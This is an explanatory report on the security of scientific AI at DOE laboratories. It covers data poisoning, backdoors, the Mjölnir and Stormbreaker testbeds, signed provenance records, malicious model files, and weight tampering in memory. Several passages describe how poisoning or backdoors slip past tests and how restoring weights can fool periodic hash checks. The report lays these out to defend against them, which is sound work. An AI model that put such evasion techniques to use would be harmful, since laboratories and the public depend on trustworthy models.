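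This is older work on a simple task, and sentiment classifiers are usually tiny compared with current language models. If the classifier has only two labels, the 90% should be compared with the 50% error rate of random guessing. The study is better evidence that two weak methods can be strong in combination than that 0.5% is enough to poison a modern scientific model.

A second Oak Ridge study, *Semantic Stealth*, used language models to write short passages that change a sentiment classifier's answer when added to a film review. The passages are grammatical and fit the review, so they should get past a perplexity filter like the one in Argonne's design. The attacker needs to see only the classifier's confidence scores, not its parameters. Returning only labels would therefore make the attack harder, although an attacker could still learn something from them.

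*Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models* (2025) is more relevant to science. Super-resolution models sharpen blurry images, such as those from satellites. The researchers trained one to produce sharp, convincing images that a second model misclassified. Once the model was in use, the attacker did not need to see the blurry images or know the correct labels. The images would look good to a laboratory that tested only the sharpening model, so this attack is a good argument for testing the whole chain of models together.

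### Livermore's attack on certified robustness

Livermore was studying data poisoning well before it launched a testbed. In 2021 its computer scientist Bhavya Kailkhura and colleagues at Tulane University and IBM Research showed that poisoned training data can ruin certified robustness, the mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter a model's answer. Datanami's *LLNL Researcher’s Conference Papers Highlight Importance of Data Security to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that the team changed training images too slightly for a person to notice. In several cases this cut average certified accuracy, the share of answers that are both correct and guaranteed, to zero for a whole class of images.

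The attack worked even on models trained for randomised smoothing, where the guarantee shrinks when fewer of the noisy runs agree. In the earlier example, with noise of 0.3, 99% agreement gave a limit of 0.70. If poisoning reduces agreement to 60%, the limit falls to 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.08. The majority answer may still be correct and the mathematics is still valid, but the guarantee covers only much smaller changes to the input.

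A laboratory could detect this damage by measuring certified accuracy on clean test data for each class separately. Suppose there are ten equal-sized classes, each with 60% certified accuracy. Reducing one class to zero would lower the average only to 54%, and staff could easily attribute that drop to an unlucky training run.

Kailkhura concluded that developers had focused too much on training methods and too little on data quality. A companion paper looked at how to measure the worth of each training record with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A record's Shapley value is its average contribution to the model's performance over every combination of the other records. For example, a model might be 50% accurate with no data, 70% with record A, 60% with record B and 75% with both. A adds 20 points by itself and 15 after B, so its value is 17.5 points, and B's is 7.5.

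Thirty records have more than a billion combinations, so computing exact values is impractical for real datasets. The team found that an approximation based on a much simpler model could pick out mislabelled records and rank the others by importance. Finding deliberate poison is harder, because a record that damages only the guarantee may look useful if performance is measured by ordinary accuracy. Kailkhura described a long-term aim of developing an algorithm that could separate clean data from poisoned data.

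Kailkhura and IBM's Pin-Yu Chen co-wrote the poisoning paper and later worked on the attack on FourCastNet's weather forecasts. Mjölnir is a more practical project that tests other people's finished models.

### The Mjölnir AI Testbed

Livermore built Mjölnir with DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) explains that it is for models that help to plan, run or manage energy systems. Electricity companies, grid operators, suppliers and researchers can all apply to use it. A user uploads a model and runs a variety of attacks on it. The results cover three things:

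- how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely
- how likely it is to expose sensitive or proprietary data
- how well it performs when something else has failed or an attacker has compromised it.

Users can compare several models' results to see which is the most robust and by how much. For example, an electricity company could test two suppliers' forecasting models before buying one.

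The department has not said which attacks Mjölnir runs. The first two measures suggest that it alters inputs and tries to recover training data. It is less clear whether it looks for backdoors, which are hard to find in a finished model without knowing the trigger. DOE and Livermore do not seem to have published any technical documentation or test results by early December 2026, and FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* gives no details of either. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses in grid software would help attackers. But Livermore could publish the methods, or results for a few public models, without exposing any company.

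Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far to trust a good result. NIST's *Why Dioptra*, which introduces the agency's software for testing AI models, explains that researchers have often evaluated defences under a narrow range of conditions, so it is hard to know whether the results hold for other attacks.

### How the assumed attacker changes the ranking

A ranking of models can reverse when the attacker gets stronger. The heat-exchanger models that Roy and colleagues tested show this clearly:

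| Inputs the attacker can change | Most robust model (attack success) | Least robust model (attack success) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOMAD (8.6%) | POD-DeepONet (24.5%) |
| 3 | MIMONet (13.1%) | S-DeepONet (94.5%) |
| 10 | POD-DeepONet (29.6%) | S-DeepONet (100%) |

A different model performs best in each row, and POD-DeepONet is the worst against the weakest attacker but the best against the strongest. A buyer who saw only the first row would reject it, which would be a mistake if an attacker could reach ten sensors. A laboratory therefore has to decide which inputs an attacker could realistically change, and by how much, before it compares models.

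Because users upload the model itself, Mjölnir could in principle run white-box attacks, which use knowledge of the model's internals and are usually the strongest. These attacks are a sensible test for a model with public parameters. For a private model, they may overstate the risk, and relying on them could favour a model that is hard to attack with gradients but easy to attack with simple queries.

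The margin of error in comparing two models also depends on how many cases the testbed tries. Suppose an attack succeeds in 10% of 200 cases against one model and 15% of 200 against another. The 5-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, or perhaps somewhat less if both models faced the same cases. With 2,000 cases each, the margin of error would be about 2 points, and the buyer could be fairly confident in the ranking.

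A pass also applies only to the version the testers attacked. Fine-tuning can introduce new weaknesses, and new attacks appear after the test. NIST similarly cited Vassilev's proof in arguing for continuous monitoring and updating. A failed test is more informative than a pass, since one successful attack proves that a weakness exists.

### Stormbreaker and tests of complete systems

In July 2026, CESER and Livermore extended Mjölnir to language models and AI agents with a second testbed, Stormbreaker. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks vary only the model. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, its tools and the system it works on. Results in *SciHazard* support this argument, since DeepSeek-R1 refused far fewer hazardous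 questions inside a research agent than by itself.

Stormbreaker has two main methods. Configuration transfer changes one or more parts of the system and measures the effect. Limit discovery makes a task steadily harder until the model fails.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so testers have to choose which ones matter. Three options for each of the six factors give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Changing one factor at a time from a standard set-up needs only 13 tests, but it would miss a danger that appears only when, say, a certain tool and a certain instruction occur together.

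Stormbreaker measures what a model can do as well as how it fails. Operators can use it to judge how much an agent would help someone defend or attack a grid, so a high score could be desirable or worrying, depending on the task.

Neither testbed's announcement describes a way to measure how a model's mistake would affect the grid. A false forecast might cause a blackout, or an operator might catch it in time. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes STAISYS, a project that could help. It will put AI models inside emulated energy systems, simulate attacks on them and estimate the effects, with margins of error. CESER is funding it through AI-FORTS, a programme that also covers AI-enabled attacks and AI tools for defenders. Sandia announced the funding in August 2026, so results will probably take some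 time.

### The risk of uploading a model

To use Mjölnir, a company has to hand over a copy of its model. The copy may contain recoverable training data, such as the layout of a grid or the habits of its customers. Anyone who stole it could also take their time developing white-box attacks on the model. A testbed that many companies use would hold a collection of their models and records of which attacks worked on each, making it a very attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

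The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* explains that seven national laboratories have dedicated AI testbeds, and that the department runs separate systems for open research, controlled unclassified information and classified data. DOE does not seem to have said which of these kinds of data Mjölnir can accept, how long it keeps the models or who can see the results, so a company should ask before it uploads anything.

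Testers could instead send queries to a model that stays on its owner's computers. This protects the parameters but rules out white-box attacks, and the queries could still extract some training data. For sensitive models, it is better to run the tests where the model is kept. A laboratory can install NIST's Dioptra, for example, on its own machines. A model tuned on classified data can only sensibly be tested on a system approved for that data.

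### From the power grid to other sciences

Mjölnir's approach should suit models like those used in the power industry. A model that predicts demand or voltage takes numerical inputs, and engineers can often use conventional grid software to calculate the right answer when those inputs are altered. They can then use the testbed to determine whether an attack has made the model wrong or has only changed the situation the inputs describe.

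Other scientific models are harder to score. Testers of a DNA model often have no quick way to find out what an altered gene would do. A weather model produces millions of numbers, so testers must first decide which errors matter. The test for leaks also has to change, because a DNA sequence that matches the training data may not be a leak. A laboratory could probably reuse Mjölnir's software for managing tests and comparing models, but it would need to work with its own scientists to write new attacks and scoring rules.

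### Similar centres abroad

Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with £8.22 million of initial government funding. It brings intelligence and defence agencies together with universities and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. CAISER is its closest American counterpart, because both were set up for research rather than as services to which companies upload models.

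Italy's AI Security Lab has concentrated on commercial language models. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026) describes a study, led by Nicola Franco, of how well leading models withstand automated jailbreaks. The lab published it on 15 June 2026 as one of the first independent European assessments of its kind. Such a study can help a laboratory choose between commercial models, but a laboratory that has trained its own model still has to arrange tests for it.

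## Records of origin and integrity checks for data and model files

A laboratory that relies on a test result from Oak Ridge or Livermore has to know that it is running the version of the model the testers attacked. It also has to know where the training data came from, because tests of a finished model can easily miss a backdoor. Provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and what has changed since, can help with both.

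### The VERITAS project

In 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $896,000 over three years to VERITAS (VERified Infrastructure for Trustworthy AI in Science), a project led by Anita Nikolich at the University of Illinois. The project responds to the concern that conventional security tools may not recognise poisoned data or a backdoor, so a computing centre could pass every ordinary check while its users publish wrong results (University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, *NSF backs new effort to secure scientific AI*, 2026).

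In the first part of VERITAS, projects with large allocations of supercomputer time will try out standard model cards and datasheets for datasets. These describe where a model or dataset came from, how it was made or modified, what it is for, and its known limitations. They partly resemble the reproducibility dossiers that the National Academies propose for DOE.

The second part is a new job, the AI Assurance Engineer, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Before a selected project runs, the engineer will:

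- scan its model files for unsafe or malicious behaviour
- examine its software for vulnerabilities
- assess the risks of any autonomous agents, which may have permission to alter data or operate laboratory tools.

The engineer will review only some of the technically novel projects. If a thorough review took a week, one person could do about 45 a year. A tampered copy of a familiar model might not count as novel, so it could go unreviewed.

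The third part is a set of practical exercises on the National Data Platform's education site. Students will look for poisoned data, inspect models that may be compromised, and judge whether an agent has too many permissions. The designers will know which records they poisoned, so they could also measure how many the students find.

The grant provides about $300,000 a year for all three parts, so VERITAS is a pilot rather than a national service. The National Institutes of Health has piloted something similar for medicine, which it describes as an AI Assurance Lab that would use real research projects to develop benchmarks, testing methods and practical guides.

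A model card is useful only if it describes the file the laboratory has. The VERITAS announcement mentions neither hashes nor signatures, the standard ways to tie a record to a file. Without them, someone could replace the model and leave the card unchanged.

### The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners

The joint guidance of May 2025 that covers the classification of AI output also gives more specific advice on protecting data. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released it on 22 May with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and their foreign partners. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence contractors, operators of critical infrastructure and owners of national security systems to read it. The document itself, NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), recommends ten controls:

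| Control | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Reliable sources and provenance | Log the data's path in a signed record that people can add to but not edit |
| Integrity checks | Use hashes to detect changes in storage or transit |
| Digital signatures | Sign the original data and every revision |
| Trusted infrastructure | Process sensitive data in isolated, protected environments |
| Classification and access | Label data by sensitivity and limit who can use it |
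| Encryption | Protect data in storage, in transit and during processing |
| Secure storage | Use devices that meet federal cryptographic standards |
| Privacy methods | Consider masking, differential privacy or federated learning |
| Secure deletion | Erase drives before reusing or discarding them |
| Risk assessment | Repeat it as threats change |

The first three protect most against poisoning. Several of the others mainly keep data secret, which is valuable but offers little protection against false data that a laboratory has collected from a public archive.

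The agencies also want developers of foundation models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" makes this certification weak, because a developer who never checked for poisoned data could truthfully sign it. A laboratory should therefore ask how the developer checked the data.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short value that software computes from a file. A toy version could score the DNA letters as A = 1, C = 2, G = 3 and T = 4 and add them up. GATTACA then gives 3 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 16. If someone changes the first T to a C, the total falls to 14, which reveals the change. But if an attacker also changes the original C to a T, the sequence becomes GACTATA and the total returns to 16, so the check misses both changes.

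A cryptographic hash makes this trick impractical. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into one of 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different value. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same value, and guessing would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

A hash doesn't help if the attacker can replace both the file and the published hash. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that anybody can use:

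1. The signer computes the file's hash.
2. The signer combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature.
3. The recipient computes the hash of the file that arrived.
4. The recipient uses the public key to check that the signature matches this hash.

RSA, an older signature method, shows how the keys fit together. Suppose the hash is 4, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33:

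4⁷ mod 33 = 16,384 mod 33 = 16

The recipient reverses this with the public key:

16³ mod 33 = 4,096 mod 33 = 4

The result matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the file and its hash were now 5, the check would fail. Anyone could work out the private key from a number as small as 33, so real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits.

A large quantum computer could break RSA, so the agencies recommend newer signature methods that should resist one. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, points out that the choice of method matters before such a computer exists. A laboratory may rely on its training records for a decade or more, and an attacker who later broke the old signatures could forge records that appeared to date from today.

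### A sequence file altered after approval

Suppose a laboratory has 50,000 windows of human DNA for fine-tuning. Staff compare them with a trusted copy of ClinVar, approve the file and sign its hash. That night, an insider changes one letter in one window. When the training job starts the next morning, it recomputes the hash and stops because the result doesn't match the signed one.

The insider can compute a hash for the altered file but can't sign it without the private key. This closes the gap left by the comparison with ClinVar in the fine-tuning attack on Evo 2. The signature check works only if the insider can't switch it off, so different people should control the data and the training software.

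One hash for the whole file shows that something changed but not where. A Merkle tree, which Dahme used for a dataset of traffic sounds, can locate the change. Software first hashes each record:

leaf = H(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of raw file ‖ hash of processed file)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins items end to end. The software then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, remains. The laboratory signs the root. With 50,000 records, the tree has 16 levels above the leaves, because 2¹⁶ is the first power of two above 50,000. Staff who kept the approved tree can start at the root and follow the mismatched hashes down to the altered record in 16 steps.

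Including the label in each leaf is important. When Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, the model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Those 48 were about a quarter of the trucks in the training data, so the attack was less subtle than it sounds. Still, a hash check covering the labels would have detected the change, which a laboratory monitoring only overall accuracy would have missed.

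### Signed versions of a dataset

Scientific datasets also change for good reasons, as when a curator corrects a label. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend storing each lasting change as a new entry, signed by the person who made it. A chain of hashes can then link the versions:

vₖ = H(vₖ₋₁ ‖ rₖ ‖ cₖ)

Here vₖ is the record for version k, rₖ is the Merkle root of its data, and cₖ describes the change and who made it. Each record includes the hash of the one before. If someone secretly altered version 3, v₃ and every later record would change, and their signatures would no longer match. An insider with a signing key could try to rebuild the chain from that point, but a copy of the log kept at another organisation would expose this.

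If the check fails before a training run, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database. This is sensible for a model that people will rely on, but it lets an attacker cause delays by damaging a single record. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend keeping several copies of the data in different places, which would let the laboratory restore the approved version quickly.

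The chain is weaker against someone who is allowed to make changes, because that person can sign a malicious revision. Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring more than one person to approve each change. Even without that rule, investigators can see whose key signed the revision, which may deter an insider.

Converting a file to another format also changes its hash, even if every measurement stays the same, so staff have to judge whether a change affects the science. An NSF-funded project in Knoxville, Tennessee, listed on OpenGrants, is developing open-source software to help researchers check where data came from, how it changed and whether it is still suitable for scientific use. The project will test the software on farm sensors and health records.

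### A false record signed at the source

Now suppose the false data enters earlier. A hospital laboratory prepares labels for 2,000 genetic variants, and a dishonest employee marks 100 harmful variants as harmless. The hospital signs the file and sends it to a public database, which verifies the signature and includes the file in its next release. A national laboratory downloads the release, finds that every hash matches and every signature is valid, and trains a model on the data.

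The checks correctly show that the file is the one the hospital signed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance released with the NSA and other agencies, warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and can't reveal changes made before publication.

Dahme calls cryptographic checks the only reliable defence, but the attackers in that study include a compromised data-labelling company, which could sign its own false labels. Testing each class separately against independent labels would catch the false ones, as with the BRCA1 variants.

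Attackers can also poison public data before it is hashed. Wikipedia, for example, releases snapshots of its pages at known times, so an attacker can make a false edit just before one. Volunteers may remove the edit within an hour, but the snapshot keeps it, and a hash would only show that the snapshot hasn't changed since it was hashed. NSA, CISA and FBI cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. They recommend collecting pages in a random order or freezing edits long enough to review them. Scientific archives with regular releases could do the same.

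Catching a false record at the source requires independent evidence. For data collected from the web, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites. That would be risky for scientific databases because they often copy from one another, as they did with the misclassified gut bacterium, and copies of a record are not independent evidence that it is correct.

Repeating some of the measurements is better. If the national laboratory retested 50 of the hospital's 2,000 variants at random, it would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including at least one of the 100 false labels. If only 10 labels were false, the chance would drop to about 22%. Spot checks are therefore good at finding widespread fraud but would probably miss a few well-chosen false labels.

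Automatic filters are cheaper, but an attacker can often overwhelm them. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker could offset a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text by planting 1,000 times as much, which might still be less than 0.0003% of a large model's training data. They also suggest adding known bad samples to test whether a filter still works.

Provenance records become much more useful once someone discovers the fraud. The national laboratory can look up everything the hospital signed, find the dataset versions that included it, and retrain the affected models. Without the records, it might have to distrust the whole database.

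### Linking data to a finished model

To find the affected models, the laboratory needs a record of what each one was trained on. According to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a signed training record should cover the dataset versions, code, software environment, settings and hardware, along with a hash of the training logs. The signature ties these to the hash of the finished model file, so nobody can attach a good record to a different model.

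*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that records this information during training. A user can later submit a dataset or model, and the system computes its hash and compares it with the one in the signed record. The prototype signs every record with the same key pair, so anyone who stole the private key could forge a record for any model. A laboratory would do better to use separate keys for separate projects.

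A signed training record could still be false. Repeating the training may not settle the question, because Banerjee and Aarne note that training usually doesn't give exactly the same parameters twice. Saving the model after every step would let auditors check the run in pieces, but a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so 100,000 steps would need 1.4 million gigabytes. Saving a copy every 1,000 steps would need only 1,400 gigabytes, but would leave long gaps in which someone could interfere.

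Governments have begun to agree on a common format for such records. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, reports that a G7 working group has adopted minimum contents for an AI "bill of materials", essentially a list of components. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) lists hashes, the model's lineage and the origin of its datasets among these contents. VERITAS could save its users some work by basing its model cards on these minimum contents.

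### Model files that can run code

Some model files contain both the model's parameters and instructions for rebuilding the model. The best-known format of this kind is Python's pickle. When a researcher opens a pickle file, the computer follows the instructions, and a malicious file can make it run other code, even if the researcher never uses the model. This is one way to carry out the attack that Argonne lists as research pipeline manipulation.

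A scanner, like the one the VERITAS engineer will presumably use, reads the instructions without following them and looks for operations that a model has no reason to perform, such as contacting another computer. Scanners miss some attacks, however. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites research from 2025 in which malicious model files were still reaching popular sharing sites undetected by the sites' security checks. A scanner that allows only a short list of safe operations is harder to evade than one that looks for known dangerous ones, but it will reject some harmless files.

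Using a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, is better because it avoids the problem. The centre advises that such formats rarely have significant disadvantages. Changing the format isn't enough by itself, because malicious code can also be in the installation scripts or data-processing software that come with a model. The centre recommends storing and testing outside data on isolated systems first, and the same precaution makes sense for models. It also recommends keeping a register of the exact model versions that staff have tested and approved.

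A clean scan is only weak evidence that a model's answers are reliable. A backdoor consists of ordinary parameters, so a scanner that looks for code won't find it. Attackers can also hide malware in the parameters, although it can't run until other software extracts it.

### Compressed copies of signed models

A laboratory that wants to run a large language model on modest hardware may download a compressed copy. Quantisation, the usual method, stores each parameter with fewer bits, for example about 4 instead of 16. The developer signs the original model, but the compressed copy often comes from someone else. That person can also sign the copy, but the signature shows only who made it, not whether it is faithful to the original.

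The best check is to repeat the compression and see whether the hashes match. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of compressed models in GGUF, a popular format. None of the 198 collections suitable for the study recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression reliably. The main reason is that the exact result depends on details of the software build, and GGUF has nowhere to record them.

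This doesn't mean that the files are fakes. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four of the collections. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After working out two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a software setting that gave identical results on every system they tested and barely affected the model's quality. If publishers adopted it, outsiders could check their files much more easily.

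Without an exact match, a user has to decide whether tampering caused the differences. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the parameters could go unnoticed among normal differences between computers, and their statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted change.

The simplest solution is for a laboratory to download the signed original and compress it in-house. It should then test the compressed version, because an attacker can design a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after compression. Repeating the compression would not reveal this attack, since the compression step itself has not been tampered with.

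### Weights altered in memory

A computer copies a model's parameters (weights) from a file into memory before running the model. An attacker who can change that memory can therefore alter the model without changing its file, hash or signature.

In October 2026, a CNN report carried by Scripps News described how the security company Eclypsium had done this on an Nvidia computing platform. In one test, its researchers made a model assign a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model told a user with chest pain to stay home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute and gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

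The attacker needs network access to a component that manages servers or handles their data traffic, and certain security settings must be off. Nvidia replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says they depend on how people set them up. Two independent hardware experts found the research credible. These positions are compatible because a real attack can still fail on a well-configured machine. The risk depends on how many machines are badly configured, and the report gives no estimate.

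Researchers at the University of Toronto had already shown that much smaller changes can matter. The university's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes their attack, which uses electrical interference to flip bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor. Computers store a weight partly as an exponent, which sets its size. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits, but it probably wouldn't stop an attack like Eclypsium's, which writes new values instead of causing errors.

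Even on an isolated network, some administrators need access to the management components. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends putting these components on a separate network with its own logins and records, and allowing only signed drivers and firmware (the low-level software that controls hardware). A laboratory should also check that memory protections are on, especially after maintenance.

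Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the running model with that of the approved version. An attacker might evade this by restoring the original weights before the next check. If the laboratory checked once at a random moment in each hour, it would have a one in six chance of catching tampering that lasted ten minutes within that hour. An attacker who controls the machine's memory could also alter the checking software, so Banerjee and Aarne would prefer a check enforced by separate hardware.

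Laboratories could also, with little effort, rerun a few fixed inputs and compare the results with stored answers. This should catch obvious damage to a weather or DNA model, but would probably miss a change that affected only one storm or one gene.

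## Department of Energy rules for approving scientific models and the Genesis Mission platform

A laboratory can use hashes and signatures to check that it has the right model, but not that the model is good enough to steer a fusion experiment. The National Academies' 2025 report proposes that DOE decide this through staged trials, with stricter standards for riskier uses, but the proposal is only advisory. DOE is also building the Genesis Mission platform, which gives hundreds of organisations access to shared models, data and computers, so a bad approval decision there could affect far more people than one laboratory's staff.

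### Why tests for simulation codes do not carry over

A conventional simulation code solves known equations, so its testers know how its errors should behave. Many codes divide space into a grid, and their error is roughly

error ≈ C × hᵖ

where h is the distance between grid points, C is a constant and p depends on the method. If p is 2, halving h should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, the code probably contains a mistake. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and theory usually predicts no such pattern for its errors.

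This is one reason why VVUQ methods do not apply directly to foundation models, and the National Academies give several others. Training involves randomness, and a change of hardware or software can alter the output for the same input. A model that works on one simulation grid may fail on another. Its stated margin of error may also be too narrow if its training data contained few examples of rare but critical events. These problems are harder to check for when suppliers keep their models' parameters and training data private.

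Some older methods still help, such as testing one part of a model separately or comparing its predictions with a trusted physics code. The National Academies expect AI to require more physical experiments, because only an experiment can settle whether a prediction is right.

Until DOE has suitable standards, they advise using foundation models for exploratory research, as surrogates for slow simulations and as advisory tools, but not to control equipment, run protection systems or support licensing decisions. A model that fails under some conditions can still be used where the evidence supports it.

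A model that is meant only to advise an operator is controlling the equipment in practice if the operator accepts 99% of its recommendations within seconds. A laboratory could check for this by recording how often staff reject the advice and by occasionally inserting a recommendation that they should reject.

### Three tiers of use

The National Academies suggest matching the evidence to the use:

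| Use | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery science | Reproducible results that are consistent with physics | Suggesting new materials to test |
| Regulatory or mission decisions | A reproducibility dossier, provenance records and validated margins of error | Supporting a reactor safety analysis |
| Real-time control | Guaranteed response times, tests of how the system reacts to interventions, and documented fail-safe behaviour | Controlling a fusion plasma |

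The tiers mostly reflect how much harm a wrong answer could do, which suits reliability better than security. A DNA model trained on confidential genomes might belong in the lowest tier because researchers would check its suggestions in a laboratory, yet it could still leak those genomes. DOE would need a separate rating for how sensitive a model's training data is and how dangerous misuse of the model would be.

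A reproducibility dossier records the history of the training data, with hashes of each version, and the code, hardware, software and random seeds. A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, so reusing it repeats them. The National Academies also want a "determinism budget", a limit on how much results may vary between computers. If the results of a second training run varied by more than that limit, staff would have a reason to look for tampering.

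A dossier is much less useful against poisoned data that was there from the start. Repeating the training would faithfully reproduce the backdoor.

### A fusion controller from simulator to live operation

Most tokamaks, a type of fusion experiment, use magnetic fields to hold a plasma hotter than the centre of the Sun. A controller reads the sensors and adjusts the magnets many times a second. If it loses control, the plasma can hit the wall and damage the machine. The National Academies name fusion control as a high-consequence use but give no worked example, so the numbers and the assessment of attacks below are illustrative.

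The laboratory sets acceptance criteria for accuracy, stability and speed before testing begins, so that staff cannot lower the standard after a disappointing result. The criteria also determine which attacks the later stages can detect, because testers rarely look for a failure that nobody has defined.

| Stage | Jailbreak | Data poisoning | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator trials | Only if a language model takes part | General damage, but a backdoor only if a test contains its trigger | Yes, if testers search for harmful inputs |
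| Hardware trials | Only if a language model takes part | Damage that appears only in the version built for the real hardware | Yes, and testers can see whether false signals get through real electronics |
| Shadow operation | Attempts that appear in the logs | Damage that affects ordinary experiments | Only if someone attacks during the trial |
| Requalification | Weaknesses introduced by an update | Poison added in an update, if the tests can detect it | Weaknesses introduced by retraining |

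The controller has no refusal behavior to bypass, so jailbreaks would matter only if a language-model agent chose the controller's targets. In that case, the laboratory should test the agent and controller together.

In the simulator trials, the controller steers a virtual plasma. This is the best stage for finding adversarial perturbations, because testers can try millions of false readings without risking the machine. The trials are less effective at detecting poisoning if the same simulator produced the training data, because an attacker who corrupted the simulator would have corrupted both the training data and the test. The laboratory should therefore test with an independent simulator.

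The hardware trials connect the controller to the computers and electronics that it will use. Suppose it must make a decision every millisecond and usually takes 0.4 milliseconds, but takes 1.3 milliseconds once in every 100,000 decisions. Its average time would be well under the limit, but it would still miss a deadline every 100 seconds. An attacker might also find inputs that slow it down.

In shadow operation, the model receives live data and staff record its outputs, but the existing controller runs the machine. If the model makes no serious mistakes in 600 pulses (the short periods for which a tokamak runs), its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3/600, or 0.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would make about 25 serious mistakes in 5,000 later pulses.

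Shadow operation also can't show how the controller's mistakes build up. The old controller keeps the plasma stable, so the new one never has to recover from a bad state it created. An attacker with a backdoor could wait until the trial ended to trigger it.

The National Academies require a model to meet the acceptance criteria in the simulator and hardware trials before full deployment. They want complete records from shadow operation but don't explicitly require the model to meet criteria at that stage. A laboratory should set a pass mark for shadow operation too, such as a maximum number of unexplained disagreements with the existing controller.

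Any change to the data, the model, the controller or the permitted operating conditions requires the system to be requalified. Without this rule, someone could tamper with a model after it passed and the system would still count as qualified. The laboratory still has to notice the change, and hashes can help it do so.

Requalification is harder to apply to commercial language models because a supplier may update one without saying exactly what changed. Guardrails also need frequent updates to keep up with new jailbreaks, and a full set of trials could delay an urgent fix for weeks. A reasonable compromise would be to run a short set of tests when the guardrails change and the full trials only when the model changes.

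### Average performance and the attacker's chosen case

The National Academies are mainly concerned with reliability, meaning how a model performs under the conditions it is likely to meet. Testers often estimate this with an average over n test cases:

average error = [L(x₁) + L(x₂) + … + L(xₙ)] / n

Here L(x) is the error for input x. An attacker who can add a change δ to the input wants the largest error instead:

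worst error = maximum of L(x + δ) over every change the attacker can make

Suppose the fusion laboratory runs 10,000 simulated pulses and requires the controller's average error in the plasma's position to be below 1 cm. The controller is wrong by 0.5 cm in 9,990 pulses and by 30 cm in the other ten. Its average error is (9,990 × 0.5 + 10 × 30) / 10,000 = 0.53 cm, so it passes. An attacker who could recreate the conditions of one of those ten pulses would cause a 30 cm error every time.

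Margins of error have the same weakness. Even if 95% of results fall within a model's stated range, an attacker can look for inputs that produce the other 5%.

The National Academies ask for measurements of worst-case performance as well as averages, and for proof that the controller stays stable across a "specified disturbance set", a list of disturbances it must withstand. How useful this test is against an attacker depends on which disturbances are listed. One of the heat-exchanger models described earlier almost never failed when researchers changed three inputs at random, but nearly always failed when they chose the changes to do harm. That model might have passed a test that listed only random faults.

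A laboratory could therefore adapt the proposed trials to security without designing a new process. It would add computed attacks to the disturbance set and state how many sensors the attacker controls and how much the attacker can change each reading. The adapted trials would still do little to find backdoors.

### Fallback controllers

Since trials will miss some failures, the National Academies also want protection during use. Software should check whether each input resembles the data the model was trained on. If an input looks wrong or an answer arrives late, the system should switch to a conservative, certified fallback controller or another safe state. This can stop an attack nobody anticipated if it triggers one of the checks.

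One safe response they mention is "hold-last-good", which keeps using the last valid value. That may be fine for a slow process such as heating a building, but it can fail within milliseconds in a plasma. If the plasma has drifted a distance z₀ and the drift grows at a rate γ, its distance after time t is

z = z₀ × e^(γt)

A 1 mm drift with a growth rate of 100 per second would put the plasma 2.7 mm off after 10 milliseconds and 148 mm off after 50, so the fallback controller would have to take over almost immediately.

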